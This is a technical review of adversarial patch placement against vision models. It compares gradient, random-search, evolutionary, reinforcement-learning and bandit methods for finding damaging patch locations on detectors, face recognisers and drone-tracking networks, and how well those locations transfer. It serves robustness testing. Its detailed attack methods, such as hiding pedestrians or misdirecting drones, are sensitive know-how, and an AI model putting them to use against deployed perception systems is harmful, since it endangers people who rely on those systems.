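Testing a plain patch at different positions can reveal a weak spot without gradients. *InfraQR* (2026), which attacks vision-language models for infrared images, tries a grey square at positions along the image boundary. It keeps the position where the square most reduces the image's match with the correct description, then optimises the pattern there. It handles position and pattern separately partly to compare several kinds of patch at the same location.

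Li and Ji object to this approach because the best location for a grey patch may not be the best for the final pattern. The objection probably matters less when the patch covers part of the object. In Woo and Lee's aerial tests, the three locations ranked in the same order by mAP with random patterns as with optimised ones. A grey patch beside an object covers none of it, so it is probably a poorer guide to where an adversarial pattern would work.

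*PBCAT* divides a randomly placed patch into pieces and keeps the half of them with the largest average gradients. A large gradient means the loss is sensitive to small changes in those pixels, but replacing them completely may have a different effect.

### Moving the patch by its coordinates

For a patch of fixed shape, the attacker can optimise a few coordinates instead of a whole mask. An affine transform scales, rotates and shifts the patch, sending each point (u, v) on it to a point (u′, v′) in the image:

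u′ = s (u cos α − v sin α) + t<sub>x</sub>

v′ = s (u sin α + v cos α) + t<sub>y</sub>

Here s is the scale, α is the angle of rotation, and t<sub>x</sub> and t<sub>y</sub> set the location. With bilinear interpolation, the loss has a gradient with respect to these coordinates:

∂L/∂t<sub>x</sub> = Σ (∂L/∂x′<sub>ij</sub>) (∂x′<sub>ij</sub>/∂t<sub>x</sub>), over all pixels (i, j)

The first factor is the loss's sensitivity to pixel (i, j) of the attacked image, and the second is how much that pixel changes as the patch moves sideways. Moving a plain patch changes only the pixels at its left and right edges, but moving a patterned patch also changes the pixels inside it, by the difference between neighbouring pattern values. Adversarial patterns often vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so much of the gradient may reflect the pattern's fine alignment rather than which part of the scene is more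 vulnerable. Averaging over small random offsets should reduce this effect.

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) used gradients to position patches in attacks on four general detectors. It represented the patches as up to ten rectangles with soft edges, across which the mask value falls gradually from 1 to 0. The gradient adjusts each rectangle's centre, width and height, and a penalty on the total area shrinks rectangles that contribute little. The attack alternates between adjusting the rectangles and updating the pattern, because the best rectangles depend on the pattern and vice versa, and updating both at once can make the search unstable.

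The table shows how often the attack hid a person in COCO photographs while keeping the total patch area below 10% for Faster R-CNN and 7% for SSD.

| Patches | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed at the person's centre | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Two, fixed side by side | 10.7% | 44.7% |
| Four, fixed in the four quarters of the person's box | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| Up to ten, with learned positions and sizes | 63.6% | 63.1% |

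The learned rectangles beat the central patch by 53 points on Faster R-CNN, but location explains only part of this, since splitting the central patch into four fixed ones had already added 25 points. The same split reduced success on SSD, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that SSD is more sensitive to the middle of the object. The search did best on both detectors without the attacker needing to know about this difference beforehand. It took about six minutes per image on an older graphics card.

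An attacker can use differentiable placement without optimising the location. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) attacks a classifier that estimates how full a trailer is. The method optimises the patch's pattern using gradients from the renderer, but samples its position from surfaces visible to the camera. This keeps every position physically possible, whereas an unrestricted gradient step could leave the patch in mid-air.

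### Generating a location for each image

The searches above start afresh for every image. Li and Ji's attack, GDPA, instead trains a neural network, called the generator, that takes an image and outputs a pattern and two coordinates. An affine transform places the patch on the image, the target classifier processes the result, and the gradient flows back through both steps to the generator. Once trained, the generator runs only one forward pass per image. Excluding training time, GDPA attacked 470 face images in 2.8 seconds, while two versions of an older attack that chooses a location and then optimises the pattern took 129 and 249 seconds.

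Li and Ji compared learned locations with random ones on three classifiers, measuring how often the patch caused any wrong label.

| Share of image covered | Faces, random | Faces, learned | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, learned | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.4% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 58.8% | 76.4% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
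| 5% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The largest gain was 17.6 points, for small patches on faces. At 10% of the image, random placement left little room for improvement.

Most of the gain on faces came from finding one good location for all of them. Li and Ji fixed the 2% patch at each of 25 positions, and the best one, near the eyes, gave 73.9%. Choosing a separate location for each face raised this only to 76.4%. Faces in this dataset fill most of the image, so the eyes are usually in about the same place. Objects in street scenes vary much more in position, so choosing a location for each image could help more there.

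### One pattern at several positions

A moving attacker can use the patch's location to control what the model outputs. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) studied a network that a small drone uses to follow a person. Unlike a general detector, this network always outputs a single estimate of the person's position and the direction they face. In the attack, a second drone carries a patch with one pattern to several positions, each meant to make the network output a different false location for the person. The loss is the distance in metres between the network's estimate and the false location.

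Hanfeld and colleagues compared three ways of optimising the pattern and its positions:

- Joint optimisation updates everything by gradient at the same time.
- Split optimisation updates the pattern first. For each false location it then tries the current position and 19 random ones, improves each by gradient, and keeps the best.
- Hybrid optimisation runs the joint method, then improves the positions with the same random restarts.

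With two false locations, the hybrid method's average loss was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. This suggests the joint method often got stuck in poor positions. However, the restarts made the hybrid and split methods take about 30 times as long. An attacker could use that time to run the joint method 30 times and keep the best result, but the paper does not test this.

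The advantage shrank in the follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), which used two patterns and more training images. The hybrid method's loss was only 14% below the joint method's, and it took about ten times as much computing time, so the researchers preferred the joint method. On the compressed version of the network that runs on the drone, a single pattern gave average losses of 0.046 metres with the joint method, 0.048 with split and 0.051 with hybrid, which are small differences compared with the variation between runs. Leaving the positions at their random starting values gave a loss of 0.162 metres, so optimising the positions mattered much more than the choice of method.

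The flight tests gave less clear results. The drone's average distance from the attackers' intended path was 0.57 metres when it followed a person with no patch present, 0.47 metres with only the patch present, and 0.34 metres with both. The standard deviation in each test was between 0.22 and 0.25 metres, and Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the last improvement to the route the person took.

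### Recognising a failed search

A search that has stopped at a local optimum looks finished, because no small move increases the damage. The sign of this problem is that runs from different starting points end in different places with clearly different losses. Rao and colleagues mapped the patch's final locations in 1,000 runs per image, and many of these locations did not cause an error. Each run had only ten iterations, so some may have stopped too early. To check a result, the tester can optimise new patterns at about 20 random locations, using the same number of steps at each. If one of them does more damage, the search has missed a better location.

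A patch can also start so far from the object that moving it has no effect. The location gradient is then close to zero, and the patch barely moves. Zhu and colleagues found that a patch growing from the corner of the image had to reach, on average, 97% of the person's area before it fooled Faster R-CNN. They attribute this to smaller patches lying outside the receptive field for the person. Starting some runs on and beside the objects avoids this problem.

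The search can also become unstable if the attacker lowers only the highest-scoring box's score, because a different box may take its place at the next step and the gradient then pulls the patch somewhere else. The tester can spot this by recording which box the loss refers to at each step. When Zhu and colleagues targeted only the top box, their success rate on Mask R-CNN was 9.6%. It rose to 30.8% when they gave equal weight to all boxes that could count as detections of the person, and to 60.9% when they gave more weight to boxes that overlapped the person more closely.

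Blurred masks produce attacks that work only during optimisation. For example, a mask with a value of 0.4 all over a pedestrian might hide them, but rounding it to zeros and ones would leave no patch. A large share of intermediate values, or a sharp fall in success after rounding, is a sign of this problem. Testers should report success with the rounded mask. The published algorithm of Wei, Yu and Huang has no rounding step, so the patches behind their 93.6% figure may include some partly transparent pixels.

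Ma and colleagues reduce blurring by computing each mask value from an unrestricted number m:

M = ½ tanh(γm) + ½

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so M stays between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5, M is 0.73 when γ is 1 and 0.99995 when γ is 10. A large γ makes the mask nearly binary, but it also flattens the curve, so the gradient can no longer change the mask easily. The formula also includes a term meant to gather the mask into one place. This term measures the gap between the highest window average and the mean over all windows. As printed, the attack minimises this gap, which would favour an evenly grey mask, so the term should have the opposite sign.

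The same flattening can push a patch to the edge of the allowed set and hold it there. GDPA keeps its coordinates between −1 and 1 by computing them as tanh(z/β), where z is the generator's raw output. If z is 600 and β is 3,000, the coordinate is 0.20 and the slope of tanh is 0.96, so the patch can move. If z is still 600 but β is 100, the coordinate is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.00002, so the patch is stuck at the edge.

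Li and Ji observed this with a patch covering 5% of a face image. When β was 100, the patches gathered in the corners and succeeded on 15.6% of images, compared with 88.4% when β was 3,000. Larger values kept most patches near the centre, but success was still 87.9% when β was 7,000. On faces the centre is already a good location, so a high success rate does not prove that the generator has learned where to put the patch.

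If patches collect at the edge of the allowed set with almost no location gradient, the search may therefore have missed the worst-case location. Sometimes the edge is the worst-case location, for example when the object lies just outside the allowed set. The tester can check by moving the patch inward and optimising the pattern again. If the damage increases, the edge was not the worst-case location.

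## Searching with only the detector's scores

A tester without access to a detector's gradients can still run it on an image, read the confidence scores, change the patch and run it again. Each run is one query, and the number of queries largely determines how much work the attack takes. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from image classifiers and face recognition, with a few tests on detectors of traffic signs and pedestrians. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed their attack, PatchBandit, for object detectors.

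### Why location is cheaper to search than pattern

A patch's placement has two coordinates, plus an angle if the patch can rotate. A square colour patch 60 pixels wide has 60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 pixel values. The tester can measure how one value affects the score by raising the value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two scores. Doing this for every value takes 21,600 queries per gradient step, while trying all eight neighbouring positions takes eight. Practical attacks change many pixel values at once, which takes fewer queries but gives a noisier gradient estimate.

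Methods that only compare scores also work even though location has no gradient. They can handle a patch that moves in whole pixels, and if the allowed set has gaps, they can skip the forbidden positions.

Published query counts are not always comparable, because some studies average over only the images where the attack succeeds and others average over all images. Suppose an attack limited to 10,000 queries per image succeeds on two images, after 100 and 300 queries, and fails on two others. The average is 200 queries over the successes but 5,100 over all four images, with each failure counted as 10,000. Averaging over only the successes makes an attack that often fails seem to need few queries.

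### Random search

The simplest method proposes a random change and keeps it only if the attack improves. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to choose both the location and pattern of a patch in attacks on ImageNet classifiers. It minimises the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier gives the wrong label.

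Four in every five proposals recolour a random square within the patch's pattern. The fifth moves the patch a random distance in each direction, up to a maximum that starts at three quarters of the image's width and shrinks steadily to zero. In an image 224 pixels wide, the maximum is 168 pixels at the start and 84 pixels halfway through the budget, so the search explores the whole image before it refines one spot.

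Croce and colleagues used a 20-by-20-pixel patch, which covered 0.8% of the image, and allowed 10,000 queries. They compared their attack with the one by Rao and colleagues, which moves the patch in small shifts and normally uses gradients.

| Attack | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, true gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Random search, scores only | 87.8% | 79.5% |
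| Rao and colleagues, gradients estimated from scores | 55.1% | 40.6% |

On ResNet, random search came within three points of the attack that used true gradients. The median number of queries, including failed attacks, was 429 on VGG and 438 on ResNet. The averages were much higher, at 2,160 and 2,808, because failed attacks used every query allowed.

Croce and colleagues also varied how many of the proposals went to location.

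| Share of proposals that move the patch | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 78.4% |

Success fell when more than half the proposals changed the patch's location, as expected given that the pattern has many more values to set. Even at 10%, the search can try 1,000 moves in 10,000 queries, which is plenty for two coordinates. The experiment did not include a patch that never moved, so it shows how to divide the query budget but not how much the location search contributed.

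### Evolution and particle swarms

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and combines them, whereas random search improves one candidate at a time. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used differential evolution to place ordinary cartoon stickers on photographs of faces. They kept the pattern fixed and searched only for the position and angle of rotation, so we can learn more about location from their results than from those of most other studies.

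The attack starts with 120 random placements. In the standard form of the algorithm, it makes each new candidate from the best placement and two others, a and b:

new candidate = best + 0.5 × (a − b)

Suppose the best placement has an angle of 10°, and placements a and b have angles of 50° and 30°. The new candidate's angle is 10 + 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 20°. The candidate replaces an existing one if it lowers the true identity's score further.

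This worked poorly for position, possibly in part because the attack numbers the allowed positions in a list and applies the formula to those numbers. If the list runs row by row with 100 positions in each row, adding 450 to a position's number moves the sticker four rows down and half a row across. Two good positions can therefore produce a new one in an unrelated part of the face.

To find a better rule, Wei, Guo and Yu tried every allowed position on 1,000 faces from each of two datasets. The successful positions formed clusters on 96.5% of the faces that the sticker could disguise in one dataset and 97.8% in the other. More than a third of these faces had several clusters. The researchers therefore took some of the new candidates from the eight neighbours of each leading placement. They also changed the objective to raise the runner-up's score as well once the top two identities had similar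 scores.

The table shows the results for one sticker against the face recognition model FaceNet. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Search | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard differential evolution | 29.0% | 1,107 |
| With the changing objective | 42.0% | 764 |
| With the neighbour search | 54.8% | 871 |
| With both | 76.3% | 478 |
| Every position at 30 angles, stopping at the first success | 79.5% | 11,640 |

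The full method found a successful placement for nearly every face that had one, with about 4% of the exhaustive search's queries. The evaluation lacks a comparison with random placements using the same number of queries. The method's first 120 placements are already random, and successful positions form large clusters, so the best of 478 random placements might also have done well.

Wei, Guo and Yu then attacked a YOLO detector trained on Chinese traffic signs, pasting a sticker on the sign. The attack made the detector miss the sign or give it the wrong class in 83.5% of images, after an average of 435 queries, and mAP fell from 0.82 to 0.23. The paper has no results for the same sticker at random positions on the sign, so some of the damage may come from simply covering part of a small object.

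Starting the search in a promising area can save queries. Wei, Ruan and colleagues trained a network on a substitute face recognition model to predict a distribution of damaging locations for each face (*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, 2023). Their attack on the real target starts from that distribution instead of random positions.

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps many candidates, but each one moves through the search space with its own velocity. Each step pulls every candidate towards its own best placement so far and towards the best that any candidate has found. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this method against YOLOv5 on thermal images, where the patches were plain warm or cold blocks on a person's body. Because the blocks had no pattern to optimise, the search had about 4,000 times fewer values to set than for a 300-by-300-pixel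 pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) also uses a particle swarm on an infrared detector's confidence scores, for a patch described by a few shape values.

Averaged over six block sizes, one block hid 6.8% of people with the search and 2.4% with random placement. Four blocks hid 38.3% with the search and 16.5% with random placement. The search chose the shapes of the blocks as well as their positions, so the gain can't be attributed to location alone. The gain shrank when the blocks covered more of the body. With seven blocks of the largest size, the search hid 89.9% of people, and a baseline that *HOTCOLD Block* calls "manual-random" hid 88.4%.

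### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes choices, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded choices more likely. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) trained an agent this way to place patches on ImageNet photographs.

To simplify the search for a pattern, the attack uses textures prepared in advance with a separate classifier. There are 30 texture images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as the scales and stripes typical of a lionfish. For each patch, the agent chooses only five numbers: two coordinates for the patch's position in the photograph, the number of a texture, and two coordinates for the part of the texture to cut out. The attack then pastes the patch, queries the target classifier and computes the reward, which rises as the true class's probability falls. If the agent stops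 improving before the attack succeeds, a new agent adds another patch.

The attack reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% with up to four patches, each covering 4% of the image. It used 1,137 queries per image on average and covered 5.06% of the image. Forcing the classifier to output a specific wrong class took 8,643 queries and up to ten patches, which covered about 10% of the image.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the agent with random sampling, using the same textures and five choices. Accuracy fell to 1.1%, almost as low as with the agent, but the average number of queries rose to 3,522.5. Learning therefore reduced the number of queries by about two thirds, while most of the drop in accuracy came from the small search space.

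A small search space also limits what the attack can find. When Croce and colleagues restricted PatchAttack to a single patch of 20 by 20 pixels, it succeeded on 46.1% of images against VGG, compared with 87.8% for random search. PatchAttack can only cut pieces from ready-made textures, whereas random search can set every pixel. Yang and colleagues also designed PatchAttack for conditions very different from one tiny patch.

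### Why a pattern is tied to its location

The sticker attack leaves the pattern unchanged, and PatchAttack chooses it from a fixed collection. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions*, Wei and colleagues let the pattern adapt to its location.

The researchers optimised patterns at fixed places on faces, and the results resembled the nearby features. A pattern beside the left eye came to look like an eye of a different shape from the person's own, and a pattern on an eyebrow looked like an altered eyebrow. The researchers then tried finished patterns at every allowed position. The patterns still produced the intended wrong identity only close to their original positions, and the model's confidence in that identity fell as the pattern moved away.

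They argue against optimising the patch's pattern and location in turns, as Rao and colleagues did, because a pattern fitted to its current location does less damage at every distant one, even where a new pattern would do more. The search then makes only short moves and never reaches the better location.

Attacks differ in how much a patch's effect depends on its exact position. Moving the finished patches by two pixels did not reduce the success rate on FaceNet. Moving them by five pixels, a sixth of the patch's width, reduced it from 96.65% to 79.24% on FaceNet and from 72.09% to 53.11% on ArcFace50. By contrast, the centre-trained pattern that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used against YOLOv3 lost most of its effect after a shift of one pixel.

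#### Choosing six numbers at once

Wei and colleagues avoided searching over pixels by computing the pattern on surrogate models, which are other face recognition models whose gradients the attacker can compute. The pattern maximises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

L = ρ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>1</sub> + ρ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>2</sub> + ρ<sub>3</sub> L<sub>3</sub>

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the loss on surrogate i, and the weights ρ<sub>i</sub> sum to one. If the target model behaves like the second surrogate, a larger ρ<sub>2</sub> should make the pattern transfer better. The attack therefore has to set six numbers: two coordinates, three weights and the size of the gradient steps.

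A neural network makes these choices. It takes the face image and outputs one map M<sub>i</sub> per surrogate, each the same size as the image. The probability of each position is the average of the maps after a softmax, a function that turns a list of values into probabilities summing to one:

P(position) = ⅓ [softmax(M<sub>1</sub>) + softmax(M<sub>2</sub>) + softmax(M<sub>3</sub>)]

Positions that would cover the eyes, nose or mouth get a probability of zero. The average value of each map sets the typical weight of its surrogate. A final layer converts the position probabilities into probabilities for 20 possible step sizes.

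In each of up to 50 rounds, the attack samples five combinations of location, weights and step size. For each combination, it computes a pattern on the surrogates in 150 gradient steps, pastes the patch, and queries the target model once. The reward is one minus the true identity's score. The attack then adjusts the network to make the better-rewarded combinations more likely. The network starts from random values for every new face, so it needs no training beforehand.

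| Target model | Any wrong identity | Queries | One chosen identity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.65% | 11 | 72.83% | 27 |
| ArcFace34 | 72.86% | 18 | 50.28% | 66 |
| ArcFace50 | 72.09% | 27 | 49.50% | 36 |
| CosFace50 | 62.50% | 23 | 40.08% | 77 |
| Commercial service | 52.19% | 46 | 37.56% | 91 |

These query counts, which again cover only successful attacks, are far below those of the other attacks compared. On FaceNet, a version of Rao and colleagues' attack with estimated gradients succeeded on 76.82% of faces after 1,105 queries, PatchAttack on 94.54% after 1,204, and the sticker search on 48.82% after 408. Wei and colleagues conclude that choosing the pattern and location together works better than alternating between them.

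The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because much of the attack's success comes from the surrogates. Eleven queries at five per round is just over two rounds, so the typical successful attack on FaceNet had updated its network only about twice. Most of its success must come from patterns that transferred from the surrogates at one of the first ten or so locations. Running the same attack with purely random choices would show how much the learning added. The query counts also leave out the gradient computations on the surrogates, which total 11 × 150 × 3 = 4,950 for 11 queries and three models.

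The GenAP method gives some idea of what the surrogates achieve without a location search. It uses them to optimise a patch for a fixed place, without querying the target. It succeeded on 58.50% of faces against FaceNet and 56.50% against CosFace50, the latter 6 points below the full attack. However, GenAP had an advantage if it used its usual place over the eyes and eyebrows, because Wei and colleagues did not let their own patch cover that area.

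In their ablation, searching for the location alone, with equal weights and a fixed step size, gave an average success rate of 69.80%. Adding the weights and then the step size to the search raised it further. Every version searched for the location, so the ablation doesn't measure how much that search contributed. On the three models with reported figures, between 43% and 58% of patches were placed between the eyebrows. Li and Ji's best single position for faces was also near the eyes.

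Wei and colleagues attacked traffic sign detection by NanoDet, a small detector that can run on a phone, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 as surrogates. The patch was 30 by 15 pixels and had to stay within the sign's bounding box, so the experiment did not test patches placed beside a sign. The attack caused some error on 68.57% of images after 36 queries, and an error chosen by the attacker on 45.62% after 45 queries. In the examples shown, NanoDet still found the sign but gave it the wrong class.

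### PatchBandit

PatchBandit attacks detectors without surrogates. It lays a grid of candidate locations over the image and describes each one by four features: closeness to an object, overlap with it, texture and contact with the image border. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a location using the features and the results so far.
2. Make several copies of the current pattern with different random noise, paste each one at that location, and query the detector.
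3. Move the pattern towards the copies that lowered the original class's confidence most.
4. Stop if the attack has succeeded. If several rounds have passed without progress, enlarge the patch and build a new grid.

#### One sampling step

The attack predicts the reward at a location by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The reward is the fall in confidence, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 is a reward of 0.20. At first the weights are very uncertain. Thompson sampling handles this by drawing one plausible set of weights at random and choosing the location that looks best under that set:

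w ∼ N(A<sup>−1</sup>b, σ²A<sup>−1</sup>)

chosen location = the ℓ that maximises w · φ(ℓ)

Here φ(ℓ) is the list of four features at location ℓ, and N is a bell-curve distribution whose centre, A<sup>−1</sup>b, is the current best estimate of the weights. After each reward r, the attack adds φφ<sup>T</sup> to the matrix A and rφ to the vector b. As A grows, the spread of the distribution shrinks and the choices become less random.

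Suppose the best estimate of the weights is 0.20 for closeness to an object, 0.25 for overlap, 0.10 for texture and −0.10 for touching the border. The random draw gives 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and −0.15.

| | On the object | Beside the object | Image corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Texture | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Border | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted reward, best estimate | **0.43** | 0.27 | −0.03 |
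| Predicted reward, random draw | 0.44 | **0.45** | −0.02 |

Thompson sampling tries the location beside the object because its random draw happened to give more weight to texture than to overlap, whereas a method that always followed its best estimate would put the patch on the object. If the reward there is 0.20, below the expected 0.27, the update lowers the prediction for that location and for others with similar features. The corner is unlikely to have the highest predicted reward under any plausible draw, so the attack wastes few queries on it.

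The method cannot distinguish between two locations with the same features, even if one covers a pedestrian's head and the other a leg. Its rewards also depend on when the attack visits a location. Because the pattern improves and the patch grows over time, a location visited late tends to earn a higher reward than it would have at the start, and the model associates the increase with the location's features. The pattern also carries over as the patch moves, so if detector patterns are tied to their locations, as face patterns are, each long move loses some of the progress made on the pattern.

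#### Results on three detectors

Under their strict rule, MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector's confidence in the original class ends at 0.10 or lower. By that rule, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, about nine times as much as for Faster R-CNN.

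Patch size explains part of the success on YOLOv5. The success rate was 48.2% with the patch fixed at 80 pixels wide (3.7% of the image) and 71.1% at 160 pixels (14.8%). Letting the patch grow did better than either fixed size, probably because a pattern already improved at a small size gives the larger patch a good starting point.

The researchers also printed one patch, placed it on a bottle, and photographed it in four conditions. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected the bottle with a confidence above 0.90.

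| Condition | Top prediction with the patch |
|---|---|
| Original bottle, 40 cm, from the front | Chair, 0.59 |
| Original bottle, 50 cm, tilted 10° | TV monitor, 0.35 |
| Second bottle, 54 cm | Bottle, 0.41, box in the wrong place |
| Third bottle, 54 cm | Bottle, 0.81, box in the wrong place |

The last two results would fail the rule used for the image files, because the bottle's score stayed well above 0.10. The first two might pass, but the paper does not give the bottle's remaining score. The pilot had no plain patch or second location for comparison, so it cannot show whether the location mattered.

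#### How many queries it needs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report two median query counts for the same attack on YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079. The 49 is probably the number of rounds of the loop, and the 1,079 the number of detector runs. If each round takes 22 runs and the clean image takes one more, 49 rounds take 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 runs. The same formula links the two counts for Faster R-CNN, 8 and 177, and those for the 160-pixel patch on both detectors.

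The larger figure, 1,079, is therefore the one to compare with other attacks. The paper compares its 49 queries with about 110,000 for an earlier score-only attack on a detector and describes the difference as more than three orders of magnitude. With 1,079, the difference is a factor of about 100. For YOLOS, the paper gives 290 in both places, so it is unclear whether this counts rounds or detector runs. If it counts rounds of the same length, the attack needed about 6,400 detector runs.

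#### What the ablation tests

Removing the location features barely changed PatchBandit's success rates, but the variant without them still searches for a location. It uses ε-greedy, which normally means returning to the best option found so far and occasionally trying a random one. The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching, both of which can find a good location if they run for long enough. Their similar success rates don't show that location hardly matters.

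The features halved the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN, but on YOLOv5 the median was slightly lower without them (1,013 queries, compared with 1,079 with them). Enlarging the patch after a shorter wait helped much more on YOLOv5, cutting the median to 529 queries without making the attack less successful.

Two of the four features also use information that a score-only attacker would not have. They measure distance from and overlap with the ground-truth boxes, which people drew when labelling the dataset. A tester usually has those labels. An attacker could instead use the boxes that the detector outputs on the clean image, but these would be less reliable where the detector misplaces a box or misses an object, so the reported query savings may not carry over fully.

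A tester could measure what the location search contributes by running PatchBandit with the patch fixed, once at the centre of the object and once at a random allowed location, while keeping its pattern updates and growth unchanged. If the detector processes 100 images per second, 1,079 queries take about 11 seconds, so running both controls on 500 images would take roughly three hours.

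## Whether a good location carries over to other detectors

The searches described so far find a damaging location for one detector, but the detector in use may be different. An attacker may have only a substitute to practise on, and a manufacturer may replace the model after the test. Whether the attack still works depends on both the pattern and the location. If locations transfer, a tester can search once and optimise only a new pattern for each further detector, instead of repeating the search.

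### Separating the location from the pattern

Suppose a tester has found the worst-case location in each image for detector A and wants to know whether it is also damaging for detector B. The tester can test B with A's pattern at A's location and at random locations, then with patterns optimised on B afresh at each of three kinds of location: A's location, B's worst-case location, and random locations. Comparing the patterns optimised on B at A's location with those at random locations shows whether A's location is more damaging to B than a random one.

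The attack success rates below are invented. They show two possible outcomes, one for detector B and one for a third detector, C.

| Pattern | Location | Success on B | Success on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 40% | 60% |
| A's | Random | 25% | 58% |
| Own | A's | 70% | 62% |
| Own | Random | 50% | 60% |
| Own | Own worst case | 80% | 85% |

A's location transfers well to B, but its pattern does not. A search on B would raise success from 50% to 80%, and using A's location gains 20 of those 30 points. At that location, however, using A's pattern instead of a new one lowers success from 70% to 40%. On C, A's pattern does almost as well as C's own, but A's location gains only 2 of the 25 points that a search would add. Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the attack transfers better to C, and would not learn that C has locations much more damaging than A's.

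Comparing the top two rows may not isolate the effect of location, because patterns often lose their effect when moved, as the tests on faces showed. *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, shows how large this loss can be. A new patch optimised at each of four positions in the camera view cut the robot's task success to 0% every time. But when the upper-left patch was moved unchanged to the other three positions, the robot still succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with a random patch. Someone who tested only the moved patch would have wrongly concluded that those three positions were safe.

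Comparing A's location with the bottom row also slightly understates how well it carries over, because B's worst-case location scores high partly by luck. The plain-patch search described earlier shows how much. A's location might also do well only because it is on the object, in which case any other spot on the object would work as well. Drawing the random locations only from the object would test this.

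Two copies of the same detector, trained from different random starting values, will not have exactly the same weak spots, so testing A's locations on a second copy of A gives a realistic upper limit on how well they can carry over to B. If they recover 70% of the available gain on the copy and 67% on B, changing the detector has lost only 3 percentage points.

### How researchers measure pattern transfer

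Most transfer studies optimise patches on each of several detectors and test every patch on all of them. Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *AdvLogo* with seven detectors and photographs of people. They used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog, and compared these with conventional patterns. They always put the patch at the centre of the person's box. They treated each detector's output on the clean images as correct, so a patch with no effect would give an mAP of 100.

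| Detector used to optimise the conventional pattern | mAP on that detector | Average mAP on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 39.52 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50 | 59.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.62 | 28.78 |

Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. The Faster R-CNN pattern lowered YOLOv4-tiny's score to 25.60, but the YOLOv4-tiny pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's score only to 55.95. A test of location transfer should therefore also run in both directions.

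Some of the damage does not depend on transfer, since a dog picture that Miao and colleagues had not optimised still lowered the average on six detectors to 73.92. A dog picture optimised on YOLOv2 lowered it to 44.13. Every patch sat at the centre of the box, so none of these figures shows whether a location found on one detector is good for another.

Optimising a pattern on several models at once, called an ensemble, usually makes it transfer better. Pintor and colleagues add up the losses of several classifiers, so the pattern has to work on all of them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns optimised jointly on two detectors substantially degraded detectors not used in the attack. The self-ensemble method T-SEA, which Miao and colleagues cite, needs only one detector. It randomly varies the detector's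 internal connections during optimisation, so the pattern is optimised on many slightly different versions of that detector.

The same idea applies to location. With M detectors, the tester would look for the location with the highest average damage:

maximise over ℓ in A: (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> D<sub>m</sub>(x′(ℓ, p))

Here A is the allowed set and D<sub>m</sub> is the damage to detector m.

### Object Hider's vote on location

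*Object Hider*, Zhao and colleagues' entry to a 2020 Alibaba contest, came close to testing whether a good location carries over to other detectors. They had full access to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and the contest also used two detectors they could not see. They compared two ways of choosing where to put the patches.

One method chooses patch locations with a version of Grad-CAM adapted to object detectors. For each box, it multiplies the gradients by the network's activations at the same positions, then scales the resulting heatmap so that small boxes do not dominate. It adds these heatmaps up over boxes, layers and detectors, and places the patches where the total is highest.

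The other, the consensus method, attacks first and chooses the location afterwards:

1. For each detector separately, alter the whole image to lower the scores of its boxes, with a penalty on the total change.
2. Find the squares where the alteration is strongest, and rescale the values so that no detector dominates.
3. Add the values up across detectors and keep the squares with the highest totals.
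4. Optimise a pattern inside those squares against the detectors together.

A further detector, EfficientDet, also took part in the vote. The contest scored each image and detector by this formula:

score = (2 − altered pixels / 5,000) × (1 − boxes remaining / boxes before)

For example, a patch that altered 1,000 pixels and removed half the boxes would score 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

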